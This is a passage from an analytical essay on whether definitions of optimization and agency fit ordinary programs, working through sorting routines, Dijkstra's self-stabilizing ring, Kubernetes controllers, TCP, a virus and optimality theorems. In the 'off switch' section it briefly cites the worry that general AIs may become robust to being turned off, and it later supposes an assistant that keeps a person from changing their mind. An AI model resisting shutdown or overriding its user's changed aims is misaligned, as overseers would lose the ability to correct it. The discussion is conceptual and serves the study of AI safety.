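Suppose each routine has reached the list 1, 2, 4, 3 when someone swaps the first two numbers. If selection sort has already dealt with those two positions, it only puts 3 before 4 and halts with 2, 1, 3, 4. Bubble sort, starting its next pass, swaps 2 with 1 and 4 with 3, makes one more pass to confirm the order, and halts with 1, 2, 3, 4. Both routines take every starting list to the same target set, but selection sort can correct only changes to the part of the list it has not finished. Neither corrects a change made after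 it halts. Both pass by Shah's definition, and bubble sort is the more robust. Franklin and Graesser would probably exclude both because they stop as soon as the job is done.

### Numbers that sort themselves

In an ordinary sorting routine, one controller moves passive numbers around. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, removed the controller. They gave each number, which they call a cell, its own copy of a simple rule, and ran all the cells in parallel. They wanted a model of biological repair that was simple enough for all its workings to be visible. An example of such repair is that if someone scrambles the positions of a tadpole's facial features, the features move to the right places as the tadpole becomes a frog.

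The three rules are based on classical sorting routines. Under the Bubble rule, a cell compares itself with its neighbours on both sides and swaps with one that is out of order. Under the Insertion rule, a cell can swap only to the left, and only once the cells to its left are in order. Under the Selection rule, each cell has an ideal position, which starts at the far left. If the cell has a smaller value than the occupant of that position, the two swap. Otherwise, the cell's ideal position shifts one place to the right.

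All three rules sorted lists of 100 numbers. The researchers then added "frozen" cells, which do not follow their rule. Other cells can move some frozen cells but not the rest. The table shows how many cells were still smaller than their left-hand neighbour at the end, averaged over 100 runs.

| Rule and kind of frozen cell | One frozen | Two frozen | Three frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, others can move it | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
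| Selection, others can move it | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the self-sorting versions always ended with fewer errors than the versions with a central controller. However, most of these lists never reached the target. A list with an immovable cell in the wrong place cannot reach it, because at least one pair of neighbours must remain out of order. Selection's average of 1.0 with one immovable cell is therefore about the best possible result.

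Zhang and colleagues give more weight to what they call delayed gratification. They measure progress by the share of cells that are larger than their left neighbour. This share sometimes falls before it rises further, and they divide the gain after each fall by the size of the fall. Under the Bubble rule, this ratio averaged 0.24 with no frozen cells and 0.37 with three. Under the Insertion rule, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and the Selection rule showed no clear trend. They conclude that the Bubble and Insertion cells backtrack more when there are obstacles, which they count as a sign of problem-solving.

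But whether the list is backtracking depends on the measure. Take the list 2, 4, 1, 3, in which two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. The Bubble rule can swap 4 and 1 to give 2, 1, 4, 3, which has only one neighbouring pair in order, so the list has gone backwards by the researchers' measure. But the number of pairs in the wrong order, counting all pairs and not just neighbours, has fallen from three to two. Under the Bubble and Insertion rules, cells swap only with a neighbour and only when the two are out of order, so every swap lowers this total by exactly one. This remains true when frozen cells prevent some swaps.

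The published figures fit this. A random list of 100 different numbers has 2,475 wrongly ordered pairs on average, and the experiments took about 2,449 swaps under the Bubble rule and 2,483 under the Insertion rule. The same point also explains why the researchers found no significant difference in the number of swaps between these rules and their centrally controlled versions. The self-sorting lists do move steadily towards their target, much as the square-root program does. They take more apparent detours when cells are frozen, but this is weak evidence for anything like patience.

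When the researchers gave each cell one of two rules at random, the list still became fully sorted, but partway through, cells with the same rule tended to sit together. The share of cells next to a cell with the same rule label started at 0.5 and peaked at 0.72 for Bubble mixed with Selection, compared with 0.65 in a control where the two labels stood for identical rules. The difference was smaller for Bubble mixed with Insertion, at 0.65 against 0.61. Cells cannot detect which rule other cells follow, and the researchers attribute the clustering to cells with the faster rule reaching their places before the slower ones. When the lists contained repeated values, which allow clusters to remain after sorting, mixtures of Selection with either slower rule stayed clustered to the end.

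In another experiment, one kind of cell sorted upwards and the other downwards. The lists settled into a state that neither rule was written to produce, with between 38% and 74% of cells in ascending order, depending on the mixture.

Zhang and colleagues use "goal" in a minimal sense, for any state that a system can to some extent reach despite obstacles, which is very close to Flint's notion of a target. They therefore see in these programs "the beginnings of minimal agency". They don't claim that the cells are conscious, and they stress that everything follows from the rules ("There is no magic here"). They also describe the rules as purely open-loop, with no feedback, because no cell checks whether its move improved the list. But there is plenty of feedback in the sense that matters to Franklin and Graesser, because each cell compares itself with others before it moves, and its move changes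 what it will find at the next comparison.

### A ring that recovers from any state

Programmers had deliberately built recovery into software long before this. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, Dijkstra (1974) considers machines that must take turns, for example at using a shared resource, with no central record of whose turn it is. Each machine can see only its neighbours. Dijkstra calls such a system self-stabilizing if it is certain to reach a legitimate state in a finite number of moves from any state. As far as he knew, it had been an open question for more than a year whether an interesting system of this kind could exist.

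His simplest solution arranges the machines in a ring. In a ring of four, the machines are numbered 0 to 3, and each holds a number from 0 to 3. Machine 0 may add 1 to its number, going from 3 back to 0, if that number equals machine 3's. Each of the others may copy the number of the machine before it if the two numbers differ. A machine that may change its number is "privileged", and in a legitimate state exactly one machine is privileged. Lecturers now often describe the privilege as a token that passes round the ring, as in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020). A scheduler picks which privileged machine acts next, and the ring has to recover however the scheduler chooses.

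Suppose that a fault leaves the machines holding 2, 0, 3 and 2. All four are then privileged, so all four could try to use the resource. One possible recovery goes like this:

| Move | Machine that moves | Numbers afterwards | Privileged machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2, 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3, 0, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 3 |
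| 4 | 1 | 3, 3, 0, 3 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 1 |

From move 5 onwards, only one machine is privileged at a time, and the privilege passes round the ring. The four machines have 256 possible combinations of numbers, and the target set is the 40 that leave exactly one machine privileged. From move 7, the ring repeats a fixed loop of 16 of those 40, which is a limit cycle, unlike a satellite's orbit. The target set's share of all combinations shrinks quickly as the ring grows. With ten machines and ten values, it contains 820 of the ten billion combinations.

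*Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1973) gives the proof that this always works, which the published paper leaves out. Some machine is always privileged, because if machines 1, 2 and 3 all match the machine before them, all four numbers are equal and machine 0 may move. Machine 0 also keeps getting its turn, because copying alone soon carries its number to machine 3.

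We can color blue every number machine 0 creates from its first move onwards, along with all copies of those numbers, and color white the numbers left over from the start. The supply of white numbers is limited, so machine 0 can move at most three times while machine 3 still holds a white one. We can relabel the values so that those three moves create 0, 1 and 2. When machine 0 is ready to move for the fourth time, it and machine 3 both hold a 2. Machine 3's 2 must be blue, so every machine between them also holds a blue number. Blue numbers never increase from left to right, because machines farther along hold older copies. The machines in the middle must therefore also hold 2, and the ring is in a legitimate state.

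The proof fails if the machines can hold too few values. Suppose each of the four machines can hold only 0 or 1, and the ring starts at 0, 1, 0, 0. Machines 2, 1, 0 and 3 can then keep moving in that order, with three machines privileged at every step.

The machines also can't all follow the same rule, which is why machine 0 has its own. Dijkstra shows this with an argument from symmetry. Suppose four identical machines hold a, b, a and b, and the scheduler always follows a move by one machine with a move by the machine opposite. Opposite machines have the same neighbours, so they make the same change. The ring is therefore just as symmetrical after each pair of moves, and can never settle down to a single privilege.

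Random choices can also get a program out of a symmetrical start. *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* (2015) is about Herman's ring of machines, which starts with any odd number of tokens and is practically certain to end with one. The conjecture is that the expected wait is at most 4N²/27 steps for N machines, or 12 steps for a ring of nine.

In Flint's terms, the basin of Dijkstra's ring is every combination of numbers, which is a wider basin than the square-root program has. The guarantee does not cover changes to the rules. If someone changes the code so that machine 2 stops copying, the privilege gets stuck. Dijkstra mentions that within weeks of his discovery someone used the first solution to coordinate two computers that shared resources. That pair is a suitable environment for Shah's test, with one user at a time as the target.

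### Software built as a control loop

Much modern software works on the same principle, usually without the proof. An early example is Sumpy, a program that Franklin and Graesser describe as living in a Unix file system. One part moves through the files, others compress and back them up, and another puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy.

Kubernetes, which runs other programs across a cluster of computers, does this on a much larger scale. Users declare a desired state, and programs called controllers keep comparing it with the current state and make or request changes to bring the two closer together. *Controllers*, a page of the official Kubernetes documentation, introduces the idea with a thermostat. Suppose someone declares that five copies of a web server should be running, and a computer running two of them fails. A controller finds three copies and requests two more. The web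 server is part of a system that restores it, though it could not restore itself. Changing the 5 to a 7 gives the system a new target without changing the controller's code, just as turning the dial does for a thermostat.

The documentation adds that a busy cluster may never reach a stable state, and that this doesn't matter as long as the controllers can keep making useful changes. Flint's definition can accommodate this, since it concerns where a system would go if disturbances stopped. Engineers have turned a similar idea into a formal requirement, which *Anvil* (2024) calls "eventually stable reconciliation". It means, roughly, that the cluster must at some point reach the declared state and then stay there. The developers of a framework also called Anvil used it to prove that three Kubernetes controllers meet this requirement. Sun's (2025) dissertation on the same property notes that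 it is realistic only with appropriate assumptions about the environment.

Such proofs are useful because many controllers fail to reach their goal from some states where they should succeed. According to *Anvil*, a failure at the wrong moment can leave a controller unable to make further progress. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) presents Sieve, a tool that looks for such cases using an approach similar to Flint's. Sieve disturbs a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate, then compares what happens to the cluster with and without the disturbance. It found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, and developers had confirmed 35 of them. *Garen* (2026) examined 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers worked from inconsistent information. Many remain unresolved, and developers often reject proposed fixes because they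 would slow the software down or break older versions.

The TCP software that computers use to exchange data over the internet has another kind of control loop, one with no single computer in charge. If every sender transmits as fast as it can, the network clogs. Chiu and Jain, in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, treat this as a control problem in which the network feeds its state back to its users, who adjust how much they send. In the best-known rule, each sender raises its rate by a fixed amount until the network is overloaded, then cuts it by a fixed proportion.

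Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 packets a second. Each adds one packet a second to its rate every second, and both halve their rates when the total exceeds 100. If they start at 10 and 70, they reach 21 and 81 before the first cut, which takes them to 10.5 and 40.5. Each cut halves the gap between their rates, and the increases between cuts don't change it, so the gap shrinks from 60 to 30, then 15, then 7.5. The rates approach an equal split, with each sender repeatedly climbing from about 25 to about 50. If someone changes one sender's rate, the gap closes again in the same way.

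This depends on both senders detecting the overload. At the second cut, their rates are 35.5 and 65.5, a gap of 30. If only the slower sender halves its rate, the gap grows to 47.75. TCP passes Shah's test in the network where both senders detect the overload, but it reaches a fair split much less reliably in a network where they don't both detect it.

### A virus

All of these programs do something their users want, but neither definition requires that. Franklin and Graesser list computer viruses as one of three classes of software agent, along with task-specific programs (such as Sumpy) and entertainment programs.

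Suppose each of a thousand computers copies a file from another at random every hour and catches a virus if the other computer has it. A clean computer stays clean only if it picks another clean one, so the share of clean computers is, on average, the square of what it was an hour earlier. If ten computers have the virus at the start, about six are still clean after nine hours and probably none after ten. Cleaning 990 of the thousand then sets the virus back by only ten hours. Cleaning all of them takes the system out of the basin, so it never returns to its target. Immunizing the computers instead changes the environment into one that the virus can't take over.

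The reviewer who commented on Flint's essay thought cases like this showed that the concept was missing learning. He argued that a theory of dangerous optimization that ignores learning also has to cover pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, even though AI and pandemics need very different solutions. The virus in this example never learns, but it passes Shah's test because the computers keep copying files.

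### The verdicts

The table applies both definitions to each program. Franklin and Graesser judged only payroll programs and viruses. The other answers are inferences from their definition and Shah's.

| Program | Agent in the 1996 sense? | Passes Shah's test? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll run | Normally no | Yes, if a scheduler repeats it | Overwrites errors, but usually ignores its earlier output |
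| Web server | Depends on the clients | Yes, if clients ask again | The clients do most of the persisting |
| Sorting routine | Probably no | Yes | Sorts any list, but stops when it has finished |
| Self-sorting cells | Yes | Yes | Each move changes the next comparison |
| Dijkstra's ring | Yes | Yes | Recovers from any combination of numbers |
| Kubernetes controller | Yes | Yes | Keeps comparing the cluster with a declared state |
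| TCP congestion control | Yes | Yes | Adjusts its rate to signs of overload |
| Computer virus | Yes | Yes | Spreads again from any surviving copy |

Every program in the table passes Shah's test, including the one that Franklin and Graesser set out to exclude. Their feedback condition separates most of the programs as people might expect, but it concerns the same surroundings. A payroll program has feedback if it reads last month's figures and not otherwise, though an employee could not tell the difference in an ordinary month.

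The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a different test. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may have explicit or implicit objectives, but it need not bring its surroundings to any particular state or return them there after a disturbance. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat inference as the key difference between AI and simpler software, and exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A neural network that identifies faces in a single pass is therefore an AI system under the Act, although Flint would not call it an optimizing system. Dijkstra's ring is an optimizing system, but it does not meet the Act's definition because Dijkstra wrote all its rules.

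## Does a program count when a person does the steering?

A scheduled payroll run and Dijkstra's ring reach their targets without anyone operating them, but most software does nothing useful until a person uses it. Shah acknowledged this problem right after stating his definition, writing that it wasn't exactly right because it includes accounting programs and video games. An accounting program and a person together form an optimizing system for correct accounts, and a video game and its player form one for winning the game, but in both cases the person seems to do the steering.

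Shah suggested fixing this by requiring that the optimizing system be "robust to perturbations in any human behavior in the environment". He said only that this might work, and he didn't try it on any examples.

### The bookkeeper and the thief

Suppose a firm has thousands of transactions a month, too many for its bookkeeper to check on paper. Her program compares the ledger with the bank statement and reports a difference of 180. She finds that someone has entered a payment of 420 as 240, and corrects it. If someone alters another entry overnight, the program reports a new difference and she corrects that too. She would miss most of the errors without the program, but it would keep reporting 180 if she didn't correct the ledger. The program therefore passes Shah's original test.

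Suppose a different bookkeeper has stolen 180 from the bank account. The program reports the difference, and he removes it by entering an invented expense of 180. The program has helped him hide a theft, just as it helped the first bookkeeper find a typing error. The accounts no longer tend towards being correct, so Shah's repair excludes the program.

This result depends on how long the change in human behaviour lasts. *The ground of optimization* describes people at work who face only brief disturbances. Flint imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall during the night, the builders replace it the next day. He also mentions a friend who is startled by a noise while doing maths homework and still finishes it. By this standard, the honest bookkeeper and her program are robust too. If she enters nonsense for an afternoon, she will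 later find and correct it. The repair works only if it also covers lasting changes, such as her no longer caring whether the accounts are correct.

Even then, it excludes the program only for that target. Suppose the program puts any amount it can't match into a suspense account, which holds unexplained sums. Debits and credits then end up equal whatever anyone types. Balanced books are a less interesting target than correct accounts, but whoever applies Shah's test can choose the target, so the program still passes unless balanced books don't count as interesting.

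### The off switch

If "any human behavior" is read literally, it includes switching the machine off. Almost every program would then fail, because only programs that nobody could stop would pass.

Shah argues that increasingly general AIs may become robust to attempts to turn them off. This argument would be weaker if a program had to withstand such attempts to count as an optimizing AI. The danger would become part of the definition, and the argument would leave out every AI that people can still switch off.

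A weaker repair could consider only what people do while using the machine and ignore interference with the machine itself. It could also be a matter of degree, because Flint's measure of robustness can apply to changes in human behaviour too.

Suppose the rival cars in a racing game drive at the player's speed, plus one metre per second for every ten metres she leads or minus one for every ten metres she trails. They never go slower than 30 metres per second or faster than 70. If she drives at 50 and leads by 100 metres, the rivals drive at 60. Her lead shrinks to 90 metres, then 81, and falls below 10 after 22 seconds. The game produces a close race even if she would rather win easily, as long as she drives at between 30 and 70. If she parks, the rivals leave her behind, and if she drives at 80, she leaves them behind. The game therefore fails the yes-or-no version of the repair, but it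 is robust to a good deal of human behaviour. The program does much of the steering if the target is a close race, but the player does if the target is winning.

### Hands, pilots and viewers

A chess engine can choose moves on a screen while a human helper moves the pieces. A strong engine can cope with almost anything its human opponent does, and with some mistakes by its helper. If the helper makes a wrong move one time in fifty, a 40-move game has a 55% chance of containing at least one wrong move, but the engine would still beat most amateurs. If the helper ignores the engine altogether, the engine's strength makes no difference.

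The literal repair therefore excludes the engine and its helper. This seems wrong, because the helper does the same job as the wire between a thermostat and a heater, and a thermostat still controls a room's temperature even though someone could cut the wire. The engine could still pass the repaired test in an environment where a robot arm moves the pieces, but by the same reasoning an accounting program could pass if other software did the bookkeeper's job.

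An autopilot may also need a person without that person steering it from moment to moment. Suppose it holds the altitude the pilot selects, but disconnects unless she presses a button every few minutes to show she is awake. When a gust pushes the aircraft down, the autopilot brings it back up while she reads a checklist. She chose the altitude and must keep pressing the button, but the autopilot makes all the corrections.

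The repair is harder to apply to a recommender system because human behaviour is part of the system's target. Suppose a woman would watch 30 minutes of video a day if she chose the videos herself, and 120 if a recommender chose them. Each day, her viewing time moves a fifth of the way towards whichever figure applies. If she returns to the recommender after a holiday without videos, she is back to 107 minutes within ten days. If she deletes the app, she never returns to 120. Requiring the system to withstand every lasting change in her behaviour would exclude the recommender, even though its influence on her behaviour is the reason to be interested in it.

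The table shows whether each system would still tend towards its target after different changes in the person's behaviour. The answers are inferences from these invented cases.

| System and target | Person is briefly interrupted | Person sets it up, then does nothing | Person acts on a different aim | Person switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting program, correct accounts | Yes | No | No | No |
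| Chess engine with a human helper, a win | Yes, if the clock allows | No | No | No |
| Autopilot without the button, chosen altitude | Yes | Yes, while fuel lasts | No | No |
| Recommender, 120 minutes of viewing | Yes | No | Perhaps partly | No |

The repair excludes nothing in the table if a program only has to tolerate a brief interruption, and would exclude everything if it had to tolerate being switched off. In the most useful version, the person sets the program up and then does nothing. This version separates the autopilot from the accounting program, but it still excludes the chess engine when its helper stops moving the pieces.

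### A two-way check

Another approach, which neither Shah nor Flint proposed, is to give the person a different aim and check whether the target set changes to match. One would then restore the original aim, change the program's settings, and check whether the target set changes to match those instead.

The accounts follow the bookkeeper's aim, as the thief shows, but the program steers any part of them that nobody checks. If someone changes the program's sales tax rate from 20% to 25%, it records tax of 250 instead of 200 on a sale of 1,000. A careful bookkeeper will change the rate back. If she trusts the program, the tax figures will be wrong every month, even if she corrects everything else.

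Either the helper or the engine can also determine the chess result, but not equally well. A weak player who ignores the engine can easily lose on purpose, but can't reliably draw against a master. If someone sets the engine to rank a draw above a win, it can play for a draw with all its skill. Flint's idea of retargetability concerns whether a system is just as robust after its target changes. By that standard, the chess engine does most of the steering.

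For the recommender, the result of the check can be a matter of degree. Suppose the viewer decides to watch 60 minutes less a day but watches only 15 minutes less. The outcome has followed a quarter of the change in her aim. If the company then lowers the recommender's target by 60 minutes and her viewing falls by 45, the outcome has followed three quarters of the change in the setting. These figures are less informative if the recommender also changes what she wants, because the settings then partly determine her aim.

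The check can also give the wrong result when someone is waiting to take over. AI safety researcher Daniel Filan gives an example in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapts a thought experiment from moral philosophy in which a woman decides to shoot a man, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to do it anyway. In Filan's version, he is trying to win a game of Go and doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears.

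Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is not trying to lose. If he did decide to lose, Shin would step in, so the result would not follow his aim then either. The two-way check would therefore fail to detect Filan's steering unless someone first sent Shin away. Shah's test also fails to detect it in this environment, because Filan's side would win without him. A program in Filan's place could still pass Shah's test, which requires only one suitable environment, and that environment could be one without Shin.

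Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the case well and counts him as optimizing to win, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. Strictly, the definition classifies the players and the board together, not Filan alone.

A reader's reply to *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes someone who is mistaken about the effects of her actions. Alice has lived her whole life in a room with a button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. She likes paintings, so she keeps pressing it. If she came to hate paintings, she would stop, and more of them would survive. The outcome depends on her aim but is the opposite of what she wants. So even when the check shows that a person's aim affects the target set, it doesn't establish that she is getting what she wants.

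### The liver

Filan had earlier used the example of his own liver to object to definitions that look only at what difference a thing makes. On such a definition, a thing optimizes for an outcome if the outcome would be much worse if the thing were absent or behaved at random. Without a working liver, Filan would die and earn nothing. He also found it hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer, if the rest of his body worked as it does now. The liver therefore looks like an excellent optimizer of his bank balance, which he thought was plainly wrong.

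Flint agrees that a person earning money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system. But as with the planet and its star, he thinks the question of which part is responsible has no answer. He also compares the liver to a car's fuel pump. The car can't move without the pump, but it makes no sense to ask whether the pump is the car's true "engine of locomotion".

Filan replied that Flint had misread his question. He thought a liver is pretty clearly an optimizer, because it reliably performs various tasks and helps keep the body stable. He was asking whether a liver optimizes for income, and he thought it did not.

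The two-way check supports his view about income. If the person decides to give money away instead of saving it, the bank balance falls. Damage to the liver can stop the person from earning, but no adjustment to the liver will make the person pursue a different balance with equal determination.

Flint refuses to say which part of an optimizing system does the steering. Shah's original definition can be applied without knowing this, because it requires only that the whole be an optimizing system with the program and not be one without it. His caveat does depend on it in at least some cases, since he excludes an accounting program because a person is doing the steering.

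The caveat matters even for programs that qualify in some other way, because it affects Shah's measure of generality. If a program gets credit for everything people can do only with its help, a spreadsheet can seem very general. It would get credit for some engineering tasks when an engineer uses it and for some medical tasks when an epidemiologist does. Shah could then count the users' intelligence as the spreadsheet's.

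Shah's repair tries to avoid this by changing the people and leaving the program alone. This resembles Flint's test for duality, which a system passes if it tolerates disturbances to the part being steered but not to the part that steers. In effect, Shah requires people to belong to the part being steered. That works for a recommender's viewer, at least when the disturbances are brief, but it doesn't settle whether the bookkeeper or the program steers the accounts, because both are easy to disrupt.

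Tolerance of damage isn't a reliable guide either. A reader pointed out to Flint that a well-built AI would still be the part that steers, even though it should keep working after losing a server. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test for the presence of an AI.

### Programs that help

Flint's condition for a well-aligned AI is that it should change how quickly or robustly a person's target is reached, but not the target itself. This suggests another way to think about a program that works with a person. For example, a bookkeeper who takes five days to produce correct accounts by hand might take one day with a program. If the program has the wrong tax rate and she doesn't notice, it has also changed the target.

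Flint's condition describes good help, but something can meet it without being AI. A healthy liver does, because it makes a person's efforts more robust without changing what they are trying to achieve. On the strict reading of Shah's test, a program that only helps in this way doesn't solve the task.

Shah instead described an aligned AI and its user as together forming an optimizing system for "doing what the user wants". This target stays the same when the user's aim changes, because it depends on the match between the aim and the result. If the user asks a capable household robot for tea and then decides she wants coffee, the robot makes coffee. By this standard, the robot is robust to changes in her aim, although it would fail a test that kept tea as the target.

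But under the same wording, the accounting program could count as goal-directed after all, since an honest bookkeeper and a thief can both use it to get the accounts they want. Unlike the robot, which keeps working once it has its instructions, the accounting program still needs someone to make the corrections. So it makes sense to treat a person's instructions as part of the task, as Shah does with specifications, and to ask how much the person must do afterwards.

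Flint's condition also needs to allow for changes of mind. If the target set is fixed when the person first asks for help, an assistant could make the system more robust by preventing them from giving up. A savings program that locks someone's money away may be doing what they asked for in January, even if they badly need the money in June.

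## Can every program pass if its environment is chosen freely?

People wrote all the programs discussed so far for a reason, and most of those programs help to reach their targets. Shah's test requires neither of these things, and whoever applies it can look at the program first and then choose, or even build, an environment in which it succeeds.

### The "hello" factory

Suppose a program prints "hello" once a minute and does nothing else. Its output goes to an automated factory that stops if two minutes pass without a "hello". While the factory is running, its robots build ten chairs an hour until the warehouse holds 1,000. They also replace broken chairs, order wood and repair each other.

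The robots fill an empty warehouse with chairs in 100 hours. If a flood then ruins 300 chairs, the robots replace them in another 30 hours. Without the program the factory stands idle, so adding the program creates an optimizing system whose target is a full warehouse. Excluding trivial targets doesn't rule out this case, because building a chair is Shah's example of an interesting task. His fix for human users doesn't rule it out either, because this environment contains no people whose behaviour could change.

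The factory needs the word repeatedly. It stops within two minutes of the last "hello", so without the program it never tends towards a full warehouse for long. A defender of Shah therefore can't reply that the factory was already an optimizing system and that the program only moved it into its basin, the set of states from which it tends towards a full warehouse. They could make that reply if a single "hello" started the factory for good.

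The same trick works for almost any program, because one can design a factory that runs on something the program outputs. The only exception is a program that never outputs anything, since an environment connected only to its outputs would behave the same if the program weren't there. So Franklin and Graesser's point about the broad definition of an agent also applies to Shah's test, even though his test requires success.

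Shah's measure of generality is of limited help here. Environments could also be set up so that the word "hello" runs a shipyard, a bakery and a greenhouse, which means the program can solve an unlimited number of very different tasks. A person could type "hello" in all of these places, so the program is not more general than a person. But counting the tasks each can solve doesn't show how much less general the program is.

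### Every deterministic program is the best at something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a similar result about optimality in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. They then ask which systems an observer can consistently treat this way based only on their behaviour.

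A system's behaviour can be described as a policy, a complete rule for what the system outputs after each possible history of inputs. The environment sends the policy an input at each step and may also register a success, which the policy can't observe. A policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success there, and uniquely optimal if every other policy has a lower chance.

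Requiring a policy to be optimal in some environment excludes no policy, because all policies are equally good, and therefore optimal, in an environment where success is impossible. Requiring it to be uniquely optimal is more demanding. McGregor and colleagues show that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) constructs a suitable environment for any deterministic policy. At each step, the environment sends a random input and registers a success with probability 3/4, as long as every earlier output matches what the chosen policy would have produced. After the first mismatch, success is permanently impossible.

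The chosen policy has a 1/4 chance of not having succeeded after one step, 1/16 after two and 1/64 after three. This chance shrinks towards zero, so the policy is practically certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy behaves differently after some history. That history has a small chance of occurring before the first success, and if it does, the other policy may never succeed.

For the "hello" program, suppose the input at each step is a light that is on or off with equal probability. A rival program also prints "hello" at every step, but stays silent at the third if the light was on at the first two. The light is on at both of those steps with probability 1/4. The chance of no success in the first three steps, including the one where the rival deviates, is 1/64. The rival therefore fails with probability 1/4 × 1/64 = 1/256, while the "hello" program is practically certain to succeed.

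The 3/4 is arbitrary, but it can't be 1. If success were certain at the first step, the policy could do anything afterwards without lowering its chances, so it would no longer be uniquely optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that an environment that singles out one policy must always leave some chance that success has not yet occurred. It must also make every input possible at every step, because a policy's response to an impossible input can't affect its chances of success.

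A policy that makes random choices can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of other policies. Its chance of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well or better. This argument can fail if the comparison covers only programs with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a driver on a motorway with identical exits who has to take the second exit but can't remember whether she has passed one. If she always turns off or always continues, she is certain to fail. Her best policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which gives her a 1/4 chance, and no other memoryless policy does as well.

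McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Among deterministic systems, being the best at some task does not set agents apart, so an observer cannot use it to test for agency. However, choosing the environment in their proof amounts to crediting a system with the belief that it must do exactly what it does or fail, and they suspect that such a belief will rarely, if ever, help to explain a real agent. Their framework offers no way to judge which explanations are better, but they think studying agents with limited resources may provide one.

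### The best policy and a robust system

The theorem does not prove that every deterministic program passes Shah's test, because optimality and robust convergence are different properties. A policy is optimal relative to other policies in the same environment, whereas Flint's definition concerns what happens to one system from different starting states and after disturbances.

In the environment used for the proof, the policy is uniquely optimal, but a single electrical fault that changes one output before the first success makes success impossible. The chair factory system recovers from floods and broken robots, but the "hello" program isn't uniquely optimal there, because a program that prints "hello" twice a minute fills the warehouse just as quickly.

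An optimal policy can also be bad at reaching its target. The forgetful driver does as well as anyone without a memory could, but she misses her exit three times out of four, so she and the motorway are not an optimizing system.

McGregor and colleagues also mean something different from Shah by an environment. Theirs describes the beliefs and goal that an observer attributes to a system, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings. Shah means an environment that someone could actually put the program in. Building a factory that runs on "hello" would be wasteful but possible. Excluding the program therefore requires a rule about which environments count, or about how well the program must do across many of them.

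### Comparing programs across all environments

Comparing programs in every environment might avoid the need for choosing a particular environment. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If some program did at least as well as the "hello" program everywhere and better somewhere, that might be a reason to exclude the "hello" program.

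*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that this never happens when the comparison covers all computable environments, roughly those that a computer could simulate. The paper uses a standard reinforcement learning framework, in which the environment sends the agent a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible.

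Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose policy B does at least as well as policy A everywhere and better somewhere. Then the two must choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter build a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is A's and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that B does at least as well everywhere.

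The buddy environment is always computable, even if policy A is not, because it depends only on a finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many states, so limiting the comparison to fairly simple environments doesn't solve the problem. The 2015 proof covers deterministic policies, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to policies that make random choices.

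A test can't just check whether another program does at least as well in every environment. In an environment that rewards only the output "hello", a program that prints "hello" does better than any program that prints something else. To rank programs, we have to decide how much each environment matters.

### Success in a broad range of environments

Flint suggested something like this in his reply to Shah, writing that an object should be able to solve its task in a reasonably broad range of environments. Suppose there are a thousand chair factories, each of which runs when a program prints a different word and displays that word on a screen. The "hello" program can run only one of them, while a program that reads the screen and prints the word can run them all.

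*Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) gives a formula for this kind of average. A policy's overall value is the sum of its values in each environment, weighted by that environment's probability. If a full warehouse is worth 1, an idle factory is worth 0 and the thousand factories are equally likely, "hello" scores 0.001 and the copying program scores 1. If all thousand factories instead run on "hello", both the "hello" program and a program that copies the word from the screen score 1. The range of environments must therefore be varied in the right way, and Flint didn't say how to choose it.

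The requirement would also exclude useful specialists. The thermostat program works only in rooms with suitable wiring and equipment, and a chess engine cannot control a heating system. The engine passes easily if the range includes only chess games against different opponents, but someone must first decide that those are the environments that matter.

Vanessa Kosoy, the AI alignment researcher who reviewed Flint's essay, proposes a stricter formula, "agency = optimization + learning", which requires a program to also cope without knowing in advance which world it is in. The "hello" program fails if the start word varies. Read literally, though, the formula would count the copying program for the thousand factories as an agent, although it does nothing most people would call learning.

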